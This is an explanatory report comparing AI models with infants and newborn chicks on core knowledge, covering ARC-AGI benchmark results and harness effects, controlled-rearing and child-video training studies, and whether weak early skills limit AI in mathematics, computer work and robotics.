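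The solver needs the object prior to treat touching cells of one colour as a single thing that keeps its shape when it moves and stops when it meets something else. Comparing the sizes of the objects uses number, and recognising down, right and up as the same movement in different directions uses geometry. The solver can think of the larger object as heading for the line, but does not need this goal prior. Accounts of ARC differ on whether it includes goals. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* omits agents when describing the knowledge that Chollet assumed, whereas *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) includes goals and gives the example of drawing the shortest path through a maze, which a solver could do by geometry alone.

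### Forecasts about the grid puzzles

In 2020, the winner of the first contest on these puzzles solved about 20 per cent of them with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Two people who attempted the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the contests, to test whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires new ideas. They define AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently. The best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent during that year's contest, according to ARC Prize (2024), though the foundation later gave the top score as 53.5 per cent.

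Two weeks after publishing those results, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" by OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Models that answer directly still did poorly in March 2026, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). So the view held up that larger models and more data would not be enough. But the models needed extra reasoning, which has no particular connection with what infants know.

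ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people took about five minutes on each instead of 30 seconds. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The foundation therefore describes the test as fully solvable by people, but a typical person would not necessarily solve every puzzle.

The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24.03 per cent, and the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 per cent with software that had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. This raised the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about 30 dollars. ARC Prize (2025) forecast that engineering would be enough to close the remaining gap in accuracy, but that closing the gap in efficiency would take new science.

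The forecast about accuracy was right. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning contest score rose to 91.25 per cent in the results the foundation released on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen won, competing as Fields Model, and three other teams also passed the 85 per cent required for the grand prize.

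The forecast about efficiency looks doubtful, because contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with a compressed open-source model, four graphics processors and twelve hours. Several copies of the model write programs that turn the inputs into the outputs and test them on the examples. Another agent then inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits the result to many engineering choices rather than a single breakthrough. A person still uses far less energy than four graphics processors, so whether the gap has closed depends on the kind of efficiency being compared.

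### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanism, and later levels combine it with others.

The designers again allowed only core knowledge, but they added basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and dropped number. They also banned letters, digits, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go".

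The score applies Chollet's definition of intelligence by measuring how many actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. Only moves in the game count, so thinking between moves doesn't affect the score. According to *Schema* (2026), the score compares the player's number of actions on each level with a human baseline, gives later levels more weight, and penalizes extra actions quadratically. If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that takes 40 gets about a quarter of the credit for that level, and one that takes 60 gets about a ninth. A model can therefore score low because it used many extra actions as well as because it failed to solve levels.

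The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level. Because it leaves out those who gave up, 100 per cent is a much higher standard than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the 25 public games. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means only that at least two people have solved each one.

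Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to remain less efficient in its actions than people, needing much more exploration even when it could finish a game. This forecast proved wrong in less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The foundation now thinks that leading models tend either to misunderstand a game altogether or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

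Some of Astra's advantage may come from the way people played. ARC Prize paid testers for their time, plus five dollars for each game they finished, so they had no financial reason to use fewer actions. People often find it easier to press a key and see what happens than to work out the result first. Astra's thinking was also expensive. Its run cost over 300 dollars a game, compared with about 13 dollars for each game a person attempted.

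### What the harness threw away

A harness is the software that controls a model's tools, its memory between steps and the form of its input. ARC Prize used a simple one so that models from different companies would play under the same conditions. The table shows percentage scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for its own tests. The last column shows scores from runs in which models could use their own companies' memory features.

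| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Company's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |

OpenAI investigated the low July score because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. It found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold only about 40 grids, but a game can last hundreds of moves.

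OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it gets too long. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much. The average tester scored 48 per cent on the same games, about ten points more than the model.

Astra's results support the same conclusion. In the standard harness, it scored from 17.5 per cent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. When it kept its memory, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". Presumably the extra effort in the standard harness had mostly gone into rediscovering what the model had already worked out.

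The harness also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which had scored below half a per cent. It concluded that the models identified what an action did but not the general rule, mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and could win a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character. It never recovered on the second level, which required pushing.

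Some of that was probably a failure of understanding, but a person who lost their train of thought after every move would also struggle to form a general rule or correct a mistaken one. It is unclear how far this applies to Opus, because the Claude models may have had memory features in ARC Prize's tests that OpenAI's models lacked. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes this as the main point in dispute.

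Better memory explains only part of the rise. The models themselves also improved a great deal, since OpenAI's best score in the unchanged standard harness went from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September. The early scores measured how a model performed in a particular harness, but they were poor evidence of what the model could do, which is a problem for safety tests too.

The Decoder also reports that Chollet rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. By that standard, the higher scores in the table are legitimate, and ARC Prize now publishes both sets of scores.

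A purpose-built harness can raise scores even further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games this way, compared with 13.3 per cent in the standard harness. The comparison favours the purpose-built harness, because the researchers reran weak games at a higher setting and kept the better result. Still, the model's weights didn't change, so it must already have had most of the knowledge that the games require.

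### Priors, programs or practice

The simplest explanation of the high scores is that the models have acquired Chollet's priors. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) raised the possibility that they might do so by training on a huge amount of human writing. The games give this some support because they don't list the objects. Zeng and colleagues point out that a player has to decide which parts of the grid are objects before working out how they behave. A model that treated the grid as 4,096 separate cells could hardly work out the rules in fewer moves than a person.

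Astra handles the objects in a less childlike way, with notes that read like algebra. One records the state of a game as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", and others list the order in which to lengthen and shorten parts of a mechanism. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote separate programs for finding a route through a maze game, fighting guards and predicting patrols. Spelke's core systems work automatically and without awareness, whereas Astra tracks objects deliberately and in writing.

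ARC-AGI's input format makes objects much easier to identify. In a grid of numbers, an object is usually a block of equal digits, and its position is a pair of coordinates. The model doesn't have to separate it from shadows, clutter or a moving background. Astra trailed people by a wide margin on the everyday scenes of Humanity's Sixth Sense, which suggests that its skill with objects on a grid does not fully carry over to objects in a photograph.

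Programs can also solve some of the puzzles with very little learned knowledge. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network. It searches for a short set of rules that reproduces the examples, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge, and it scored 13.33 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, is a tiny network that starts untrained and trains on one puzzle at a time, looking for the shortest description of it. It solved 20 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. These scores are low by current standards, but they show that solving a few puzzles is weak evidence of anything like a child's understanding.

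Notes and search do not replace the priors, however. Case and Danger supplied theirs by hand, and Astra must have learned or been given a way to divide the grid into objects. Most plausibly, large models have learned a version of the priors that they can state and reason with, and that works best when the input is already divided into cells.

Practice on similar puzzles probably helped as well. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used 3 for green and 6 for magenta, as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colours. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, though they cannot tell whether its developers intended this or how much it helped. A developer could also have a model repeatedly invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such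 puzzles, few test puzzles would be really new to it.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to prevent this by making the private games differ from the public ones. They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. But a company can still build large numbers of its own games for training, and the jump between July and September would be easier to interpret if OpenAI had disclosed whether it did so.

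The ARC-AGI-3 contest gives cleaner evidence because its entries run without internet access and the final games are private. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, did not train on the test games. It tried short runs of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. Leaked answers cannot easily explain such results, although earlier practice on similar games might.

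More ARC scores are unlikely to settle how much the models' knowledge resembles a child's. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas, which is further from infancy than what the earlier versions tested. It would be more informative to recreate the existing games with real blocks on a table, film them, and see whether a model that plays perfectly when given the games as numbers can still work out the rules.

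## Training machines on what a child or a chick sees

The leading AI models have trained on far more than any infant experiences, so their scores are weak evidence about whether early knowledge has to be built in. A cleaner test is to give a machine the same experience as a newborn animal and compare what they learn. Networks trained only on what a chick sees can learn to recognise an object from new angles, and networks trained on a few hundred hours of children's video can judge depth and pick out objects. These networks have not shown object permanence, which young chicks have even when everything they have seen contradicts it.

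### Why equal experience matters

When an infant knows something that a network doesn't, the infant may have started with the knowledge, had better experience to learn from, or learned more from similar experience. Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* that researchers can separate these explanations only by raising animals and machines in the same environment and giving them the same tests.

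Nativists and empiricists disagree partly about the quality of a newborn's visual experience. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* that nativists assume this experience is too sparse and noisy to learn from without rich innate structure, while empiricists think it is orderly enough. If a network without core systems learns a skill from a newborn's experience, then that experience contained enough information to learn it. A failure is harder to interpret, because a different network might have succeeded.

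Nobody can control everything a human baby sees, but researchers can do this with chicks, which can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University hatches them in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber where the only objects are images on two screens. This method, called controlled rearing, relies on imprinting, a chick's tendency to stay close to the first object it gets to know.

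### One object from many angles

In one experiment, 35 chicks each spent a week with a single virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object and another showed an unfamiliar one. The tests used 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new to the chicks. Across the new views, the chicks stayed closer to their own object, even when the unfamiliar object was a better pixel-by-pixel match to what they had seen before.

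Pandey and colleagues then built a virtual copy of the chamber, or "digital twin". A simulated agent moved around in it and recorded 10,000 images for each of the four rearing conditions, and five types of network learned from these images without labels. The researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representations to tell the two objects apart. The networks scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent on ranges of viewpoint that the classifier was not trained on, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

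The classifier had an advantage over the chicks because it trained on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges, while the chicks had never seen the unfamiliar object before the test. When the classifier trained on only one range, the networks did worse but still beat chance.

Some of the skill also came from the design of the networks, which were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small feature detectors across the whole picture. An untrained network with 34 layers scored 76.1 per cent, and the best training method added only 4.2 points. Training raised a 10-layer network from 60.1 to 88.9 per cent, so learning mattered more where the design contributed less. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, 2023) reports similar success with transformers, which have less spatial structure built in.

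Chicks and networks also share some failures. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. According to *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, transformers that learned from the timing of images had the same pattern of successes and failures. Like the shared limits on tracking objects, this pattern points to a similar mechanism in both.

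Machines did much worse when they had to act like chicks. Garimella and colleagues used data from 35 chicks, each raised with one rotating object on one background. The chicks also recognised the object on new backgrounds. The researchers put artificial agents in a digital twin and rewarded them for how much of their view the object filled. All the basic agents learned to approach the object, but no agent of any type learned to recognise it independently of its background.

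The object and background always appeared together, so the agents could earn the reward without separating them. The chicks had equally ambiguous evidence but still separated them. They may have a built-in tendency to do so, or they may have made better use of the object's rotation.

### Object permanence against the evidence

Wood, Ullman and colleagues, including Spelke, tested whether chicks have to see things disappear and reappear before they expect hidden objects to persist (*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, 2024). Eight chicks spent their first four days with one virtual object and nothing that could hide it. In the test, the object moved behind one of two screens, and all eight chicks spent more time by that screen during the first minute. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the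 eight chose correctly. The sample was small, but each chick completed more than 700 trials.

In the second experiment, four chicks saw events that violated object permanence. An object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other. Four other chicks saw it reappear from behind the same screen. After thousands of these events, all eight waited mainly by the screen that the object had gone behind, even the four that had never seen it reappear there. A network trained only to predict what happens next should have learned the unnatural rule, because it was as regular as the natural one.

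This is strong evidence that chicks do not learn object permanence by watching things disappear and reappear after they hatch, but it does not show what they have instead. Wood and colleagues suggest that the brain partly trains itself inside the egg, where waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina in connected patches that move continuously, much as objects do. In *Woods new preprint on object permanence*, Steven Byrnes speculates that no learning is involved, and that a fixed brainstem circuit could mark the place where something important was last visible and move the mark along with the scene. The chick would then go to the right screen without any general idea that objects persist.

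Experience after hatching still matters. Chicks that see objects jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence, and Wood and colleagues consider it essential for chicks to see slow, continuous movement.

### Words and objects from children's video

Researchers can record only part of what a child sees. The SAYCam dataset has 472 hours of video from three children, who wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The 2026 release of the BabyView dataset has 2,701 hours from 51 children.

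Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake reported in 2024 that networks could learn high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong built-in assumptions. But such networks did much worse than similar ones trained on curated photographs, as Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*.

Also in 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues taught a network words using 60 hours of one child's video. Training made the network represent each video frame more like the words spoken at the time and less like other words. The network could then match words to pictures, including photographs of objects from outside the child's home.

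*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 2,441 hours from 48 children. In a test covering 60 common objects, the model had to choose which of four pictures matched a word. It scored 81.6 per cent when its vision network had already learned from 1.7 billion internet images. When the vision network had learned only from BabyView, the model scored far lower, though still above chance. Both vision networks could sort the test photographs almost perfectly, so the one trained on BabyView probably had trouble finding the right object in cluttered rooms.

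Most of what people say around a child is not about anything in view. A commercial AI model classified a tenth of the remarks as referring to something visible, though comparison with human judgements suggested the true share was about 16 per cent. Training on only the remarks the model selected raised the score to 88.8 per cent. However, that model had already learned what the words meant, whereas a child has to work out which remarks are informative.

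The model also learned at a different pace from children. It began to match words with objects after little data and improved gradually. One-year-olds have had more hours of experience than the model but know few of the 60 words. They then learn very fast over the following year.

### Depth, movement and physics

Aw and colleagues trained a world model called BabyZWM on 868 hours of BabyView video. The model receives one frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame less than half a second later, then predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model can use the patches from the second mainly to infer what has moved. To find an object, the researchers shift one small patch of the picture and see which other pixels the model predicts will move with it. To estimate depth, they compare how far things shift between a left-eye and a right-eye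 view.

BabyZWM identified the further of two points more than 90 per cent of the time. It outlined objects about as well as several programs trained on hand-labelled pictures, though not as well as the best one. It was nearly perfect on most of a new physics test, in which a hand moves objects that rest on or push against each other. V-JEPA 2 did well on this test after its usual training but not after training on BabyView.

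The physics test is easy in some ways. The researchers showed the model where the hand would end up and counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was. They left out object permanence because it requires memory over many frames, and BabyZWM works with two.

A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. It also did well when it saw the clips only once, in order of the child's age, with some shuffling within short periods. This is closer to a child's situation, since children experience events once and in order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a similar result from 2025, in which networks learned from a single pass through the video with only a small memory of earlier frames.

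Training on video of what children see has not been enough for harder physics tests. When Su and colleagues trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, it scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, the score expected from guessing. V-JEPA 2, trained on far more video, did hardly any better, so the child's data may not be the cause.

### How much data is that?

Frank and colleagues assume that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year. The table uses their figure to convert each amount of training data into waking time.

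| Learner | Training data | Waking time |
|---|---|---|
| Vong's word-learning network | 60 hours | Less than a week |
| BabyZWM, single child | 132 hours | 12 days |
| V-JEPA trained on SAYCam | 472 hours | 6 weeks |
| BabyZWM | 868 hours | 2.6 months |
| Word-learning model of Frank and colleagues | 2,441 hours | 7 months |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.73 million hours | 430 years |
| Internet-trained vision network | 1.7 billion images | 120 years, at one image a second |

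In Oppenheimer (2026), *Baby Geniuses*, the psychologist Chen Yu estimates that large language models train on 10,000 to 100,000 times more language than a child ever hears.

Hours of video are a poor measure of experience, so the upper rows don't show that some networks learn faster than children. Networks usually go through the same material many times, and Frank and colleagues' model did so 20 times. The recordings also start too late to include the experience from which infants would have learned to expect objects to persist. SAYCam begins at six months and BabyView at about five, but infants react to some impossible events with hidden objects at two and a half to four months.

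Head cameras are difficult to use on younger babies, according to *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (2026). Its simulator generates what a baby would see and feel while a caregiver interacts with the baby. Head-camera video doesn't record touch or eye direction, which can differ from head direction.

A network trained on video of what a child sees also can't act. Yu's team found that when parents and toddlers looked at a picture book together, the child's pointing reduced uncertainty about what a word meant more than the parent's did. The video contains the results of such choices, but the network can't point at something else to learn its name, and no one responds to what the network attends to.

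Evolution is even harder to include in the table. A newborn's brain is the product of selection over millions of years, while these networks typically start with random connection strengths. Researchers have also selected the networks' designs by keeping those that worked on earlier problems, and hours of training do not include either kind of selection.

### The same test with text

Researchers also train small language models on roughly as much language as a child might hear. In *BabyReasoningBench*, Dhole (2026) tested two of them, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million, both including speech to children. The benchmark turns 19 tasks from developmental psychology into multiple-choice questions, such as where a character with a false belief will look for a toy. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, 11 for each task, and Dhole checked them.

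The smaller model averaged 52.2 per cent and the larger one 53.6, a difference of three questions out of 209. If most questions have two options, both models scored close to chance. Scores on single tasks varied widely, and the model with less training got nine questions right on working out causes from evidence while the one with more got two. Dhole's abstract describes beliefs as a continuing difficulty, yet the larger model got 10 out of 11 on one false-belief task and 7 out of 11 on two others. With so few questions per task, these results are too noisy to show which abilities a model can learn from language alone.

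### What success and failure show

Even when a network learns a skill from a newborn's experience, the newborn may have acquired it another way. Chicks and networks both recognise an object from new angles, but a chick could rely on innate knowledge that the network had to learn. A network's failure to learn a skill is weaker evidence, as BabyView shows. V-JEPA 2 did poorly on the simple physics test after training on children's video, and without BabyZWM this might have looked like proof that the video contained too little information.

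Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism". They treat the network's design, its learning method and the procedures for getting answers out of it as innate, and everything else as learned. The design matters a lot, since BabyZWM did substantially worse when they hid equal shares of both frames. The researchers see their results as challenging nativists who think infants start with extensive knowledge of objects.

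But their procedure for finding objects relies on the rule that parts that move together belong to one object, which is essentially Spelke's principle of cohesion. The network learned how parts of a scene move, but the researchers supplied the rule. If evolution gave infants the same rule, they would have an important part of a core system for objects, and a nativist could accept that they learn the rest.

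Justin Wood's group leans towards empiricism. *Solving the origins of knowledge* presents the brain as a system that adapts to its surroundings before and after birth, and models it with blank-slate networks. In *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, Samantha Wood (2026) argues that general-purpose networks can develop perceptual and cognitive abilities if they have suitably structured bodies. The group's own object permanence results are hard to explain by learning after hatching, but learning from retinal waves could reconcile them with empiricism. Even then, the ability would be innate by Spelke's definition, because it works the first time a chick sees something go out of sight.

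## Do these lags limit general capability?

Weak early skills limit AI in some kinds of work but not in others. GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics, although it scores 40 points below people on questions about everyday scenes. Weak early skills limit robots much more, and the best language models still cannot get laundry into a washing machine. Researchers have hardly tested whether teaching a model these skills would improve its other abilities.

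### When a weak skill becomes a bottleneck

A skill is a bottleneck for a task if the task requires it and nothing can replace it. Eyesight is a bottleneck for driving an ordinary car but not for writing a novel, which a blind author can dictate. Even experts can overlook substitutes. In an interview with Scientific American, a robotics specialist admitted expecting robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence managed with cameras alone by training on more demonstrations.

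A small weakness can greatly reduce the chance of completing a long task. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing it is pⁿ. For a 20-step task, that chance is about 36 per cent if each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and about 82 per cent if each succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

The chance of finishing all 20 steps is much higher if the worker can check each step and repeat any that fail. With one retry, a step that works 95 per cent of the time fails only once in 400 times, because both attempts must fail. The table shows the chance of finishing, assuming that the checks never reject good work.

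| Success rate of each attempt | No retries | One retry, perfect checks | One retry, checks that catch 80% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 79% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | 96% |

Retrying does not help if the first failure does permanent damage, as when a robot drops and breaks a plate. It also does not help if checking the result depends on the same weak skill. For example, a robot that cannot tell whether a cup is upright cannot check whether it has put the cup down properly.

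A model may also make the same mistake every time. *VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested each model three times on 161 questions about scientific images. Astra answered about three quarters of the questions correctly at least once and 63 per cent every time, so roughly 30 per cent of its single attempts failed. It failed all three attempts on about a quarter of the questions, compared with about 3 per cent if its failures had been random, so more attempts would probably not have helped much. Kimi K3.1 Pro also answered around three quarters correctly at least once, but only 45 per cent every time. Its mistakes were less consistent, so it would gain more from a reliable way to check its answers.

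### Four views of what is missing

Li and colleagues think models lack a foundation of early skills, which leaves them unreliable in ordinary situations even though they do well on advanced tests. To show how such a foundation speeds up learning, Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and their colleagues discussed a neural network that had practised each Atari video game for about 924 hours, while the human player it was compared with had practised for about two. A person starting a new game can already see objects and guess at goals, and only has to learn the rules. Astra has since learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people. Machines can therefore learn some things fast, but Astra may be fast because its training gave it the knowledge that Lake and Tenenbaum had in mind.

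Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a co-author of the V-JEPA study by Garrido and colleagues, agrees that models trained on text lack something basic, but he thinks machines can learn it by predicting video. In a 2022 paper, he noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. He attributed this to a model of the world that people build mostly by watching, which lets them foresee the results of an action without trying it. The best evidence for his view is a 2025 experiment in which Meta researchers gave V-JEPA 2 less than 62 hours of robot video, then used its predictions to plan how robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories should pick up and place objects.

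Early skills may also be unnecessary for most valuable work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* supports this by listing software engineering, science and professional work among the things the model does best. Some of the model's success comes from methods unlike an infant's, such as the symbolic notes it kept while playing ARC-AGI-3. People can also rearrange work so that it doesn't require these skills. For example, a warehouse robot doesn't need to recognise every part by sight if each part has a barcode.

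Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the comparison with children points to a different gap, in exploring and discovering causes. In a column for the Association for Psychological Science, she contrasts "the creative 4-year-old and the predictable AI". In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, 2026), she tells stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. An article by the Templeton Foundation quotes her rejecting the golem, a clay figure that comes to life, as a picture of current AI. She prefers the folk tale in which travellers promise to make soup from stones and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. On this view, a language model depends on what people have already found out and written down, whereas a child finds things out.

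Much of the evidence for Gopnik's view comes from experiments with a blicket detector, a box that lights up when certain objects, called "blickets", are on it. The box may need any one blicket (a disjunctive rule) or two together (a conjunctive rule). *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) reports that children aged four to six explored such a problem in varied but structured ways and learned from what they did. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a later study in which language-model agents reliably worked out disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones.

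Adults have the same bias, yet they run businesses and laboratories, so it can hardly be a bottleneck for most work, though it might limit original research. The contrast with children also looks weaker in a richer setting. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2026) compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in a game similar to Minecraft. In all three groups, the variety of situations visited rose quickly and then levelled off, while control over the game kept growing. The children were well past preschool age, so the result does not rule out a difference between AI and four-year-olds.

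### Mathematics and computer work

Mathematics is the clearest case against the bottleneck argument. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, but it falls far short of people on the everyday scenes in Humanity's Sixth Sense. Understanding such scenes therefore cannot be necessary for advanced mathematics.

Li and colleagues could reply that Astra has core knowledge but fails to apply it to pictures. It must have some grasp of number and shape to do mathematics at all. But if so, Astra already has core knowledge in the form that mathematics requires, and it would not need to do better on infant tests to make progress.

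Mathematics also suits models because it reaches them as text and they can fail hundreds of times while losing only computing time. A program called a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof without visual input.

Computer use is harder because the model has to find its way around a screen and can't always undo its actions, such as sending an email. Screens are still much easier than kitchens, because they consist of separate, labelled things that stay where they are, and a model can often write code instead of clicking. It can even do spatial work this way. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes 3D models of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission that Astra made with design software.

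Astra is not yet reliable at computer work. OpenAI reported scores of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, according to Atlas Cloud. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of AutomationBench and measured 69 per cent, which suggests that the set-up affects the score considerably. These totals do not separate failures caused by misreading the screen from those caused by bad planning or missing information, so they are weak evidence for any of the four views.

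### Robots

The bottleneck argument is strongest in robotics, where objects fall, roll out of sight and break. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised each task in five scenes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded most often, in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

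Success rates differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, but in 31 of 70 episodes on the other seven tasks. All the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. This is close to what Moravec described in 1988, since the models could add numbers and play melodies but could not do the housework.

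It is not clear that AI models fail at physical tasks because they lack core knowledge. A baby knows that a plate is solid but still cannot load a dishwasher, so core knowledge is not enough for such tasks. *VICTR* (2026) describes a trial in which Astra controlled two real arms in bursts of one to three seconds. It concludes that Astra plans well but that "physical execution remains the bottleneck". In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), Astra averaged 45.8 per cent on 16 real tasks. It was good at picking things up and putting them down, but never fully completed a task that required sustained contact. One failure does look spatial. Astra could grasp and lift a hat but could not hang it on a coat rack, which required turning the hat's opening to fit the branch.

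Other software can supply some of the missing motor skill. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller trained for the job. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra ready-made skills, such as walking, picking up objects and opening drawers, along with stored views of the room. Astra directed a humanoid robot to tidy a kitchen it had not seen before, and could change its plan when an action failed. Checking and retrying can therefore work in the physical world too, as long as a failed attempt doesn't break anything.

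Speed limits this approach. Williams notes that Astra has to pause for seconds to plan its next movement, which is too slow to react to a sudden change. Some of the researchers he interviewed expect one large model to eventually handle both planning and movement, while others expect robots to still need a small, fast model of their own.

A specialised system can already be dependable at a narrow job. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid on working Mercedes-Benz production lines used it to move metal brackets from bins into containers in the right order, with 96 per cent success. A second model kept track of the overall job. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials. If the figure is per bracket, the robot would place 20 in a row correctly only 44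 per cent of the time, unless it or someone else caught the mistakes.

The model is less reliable on other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93 per cent for closing a toolbox lid, 75 per cent for taking down a hanging mug and 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An earlier model scored 0, 29 and 0 per cent on the same tasks. The gaps are closing quickly, but success with brackets does not imply a general understanding of objects.

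LeCun's view gets some support from a comparison in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). The paper reports how two kinds of specialised model performed on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. World action models, which predict how a scene will change as well as what the robot should do, scored up to 42.9 per cent. Models that go straight from pictures and instructions to movements scored at most 28.0. Prediction seems to help, although the models differ in other ways too. But Astra, which OpenAI did not build for robots, scored 57.1 per cent in the lower of its two settings. So a large general model did better, at least in simulation, than models built around prediction.

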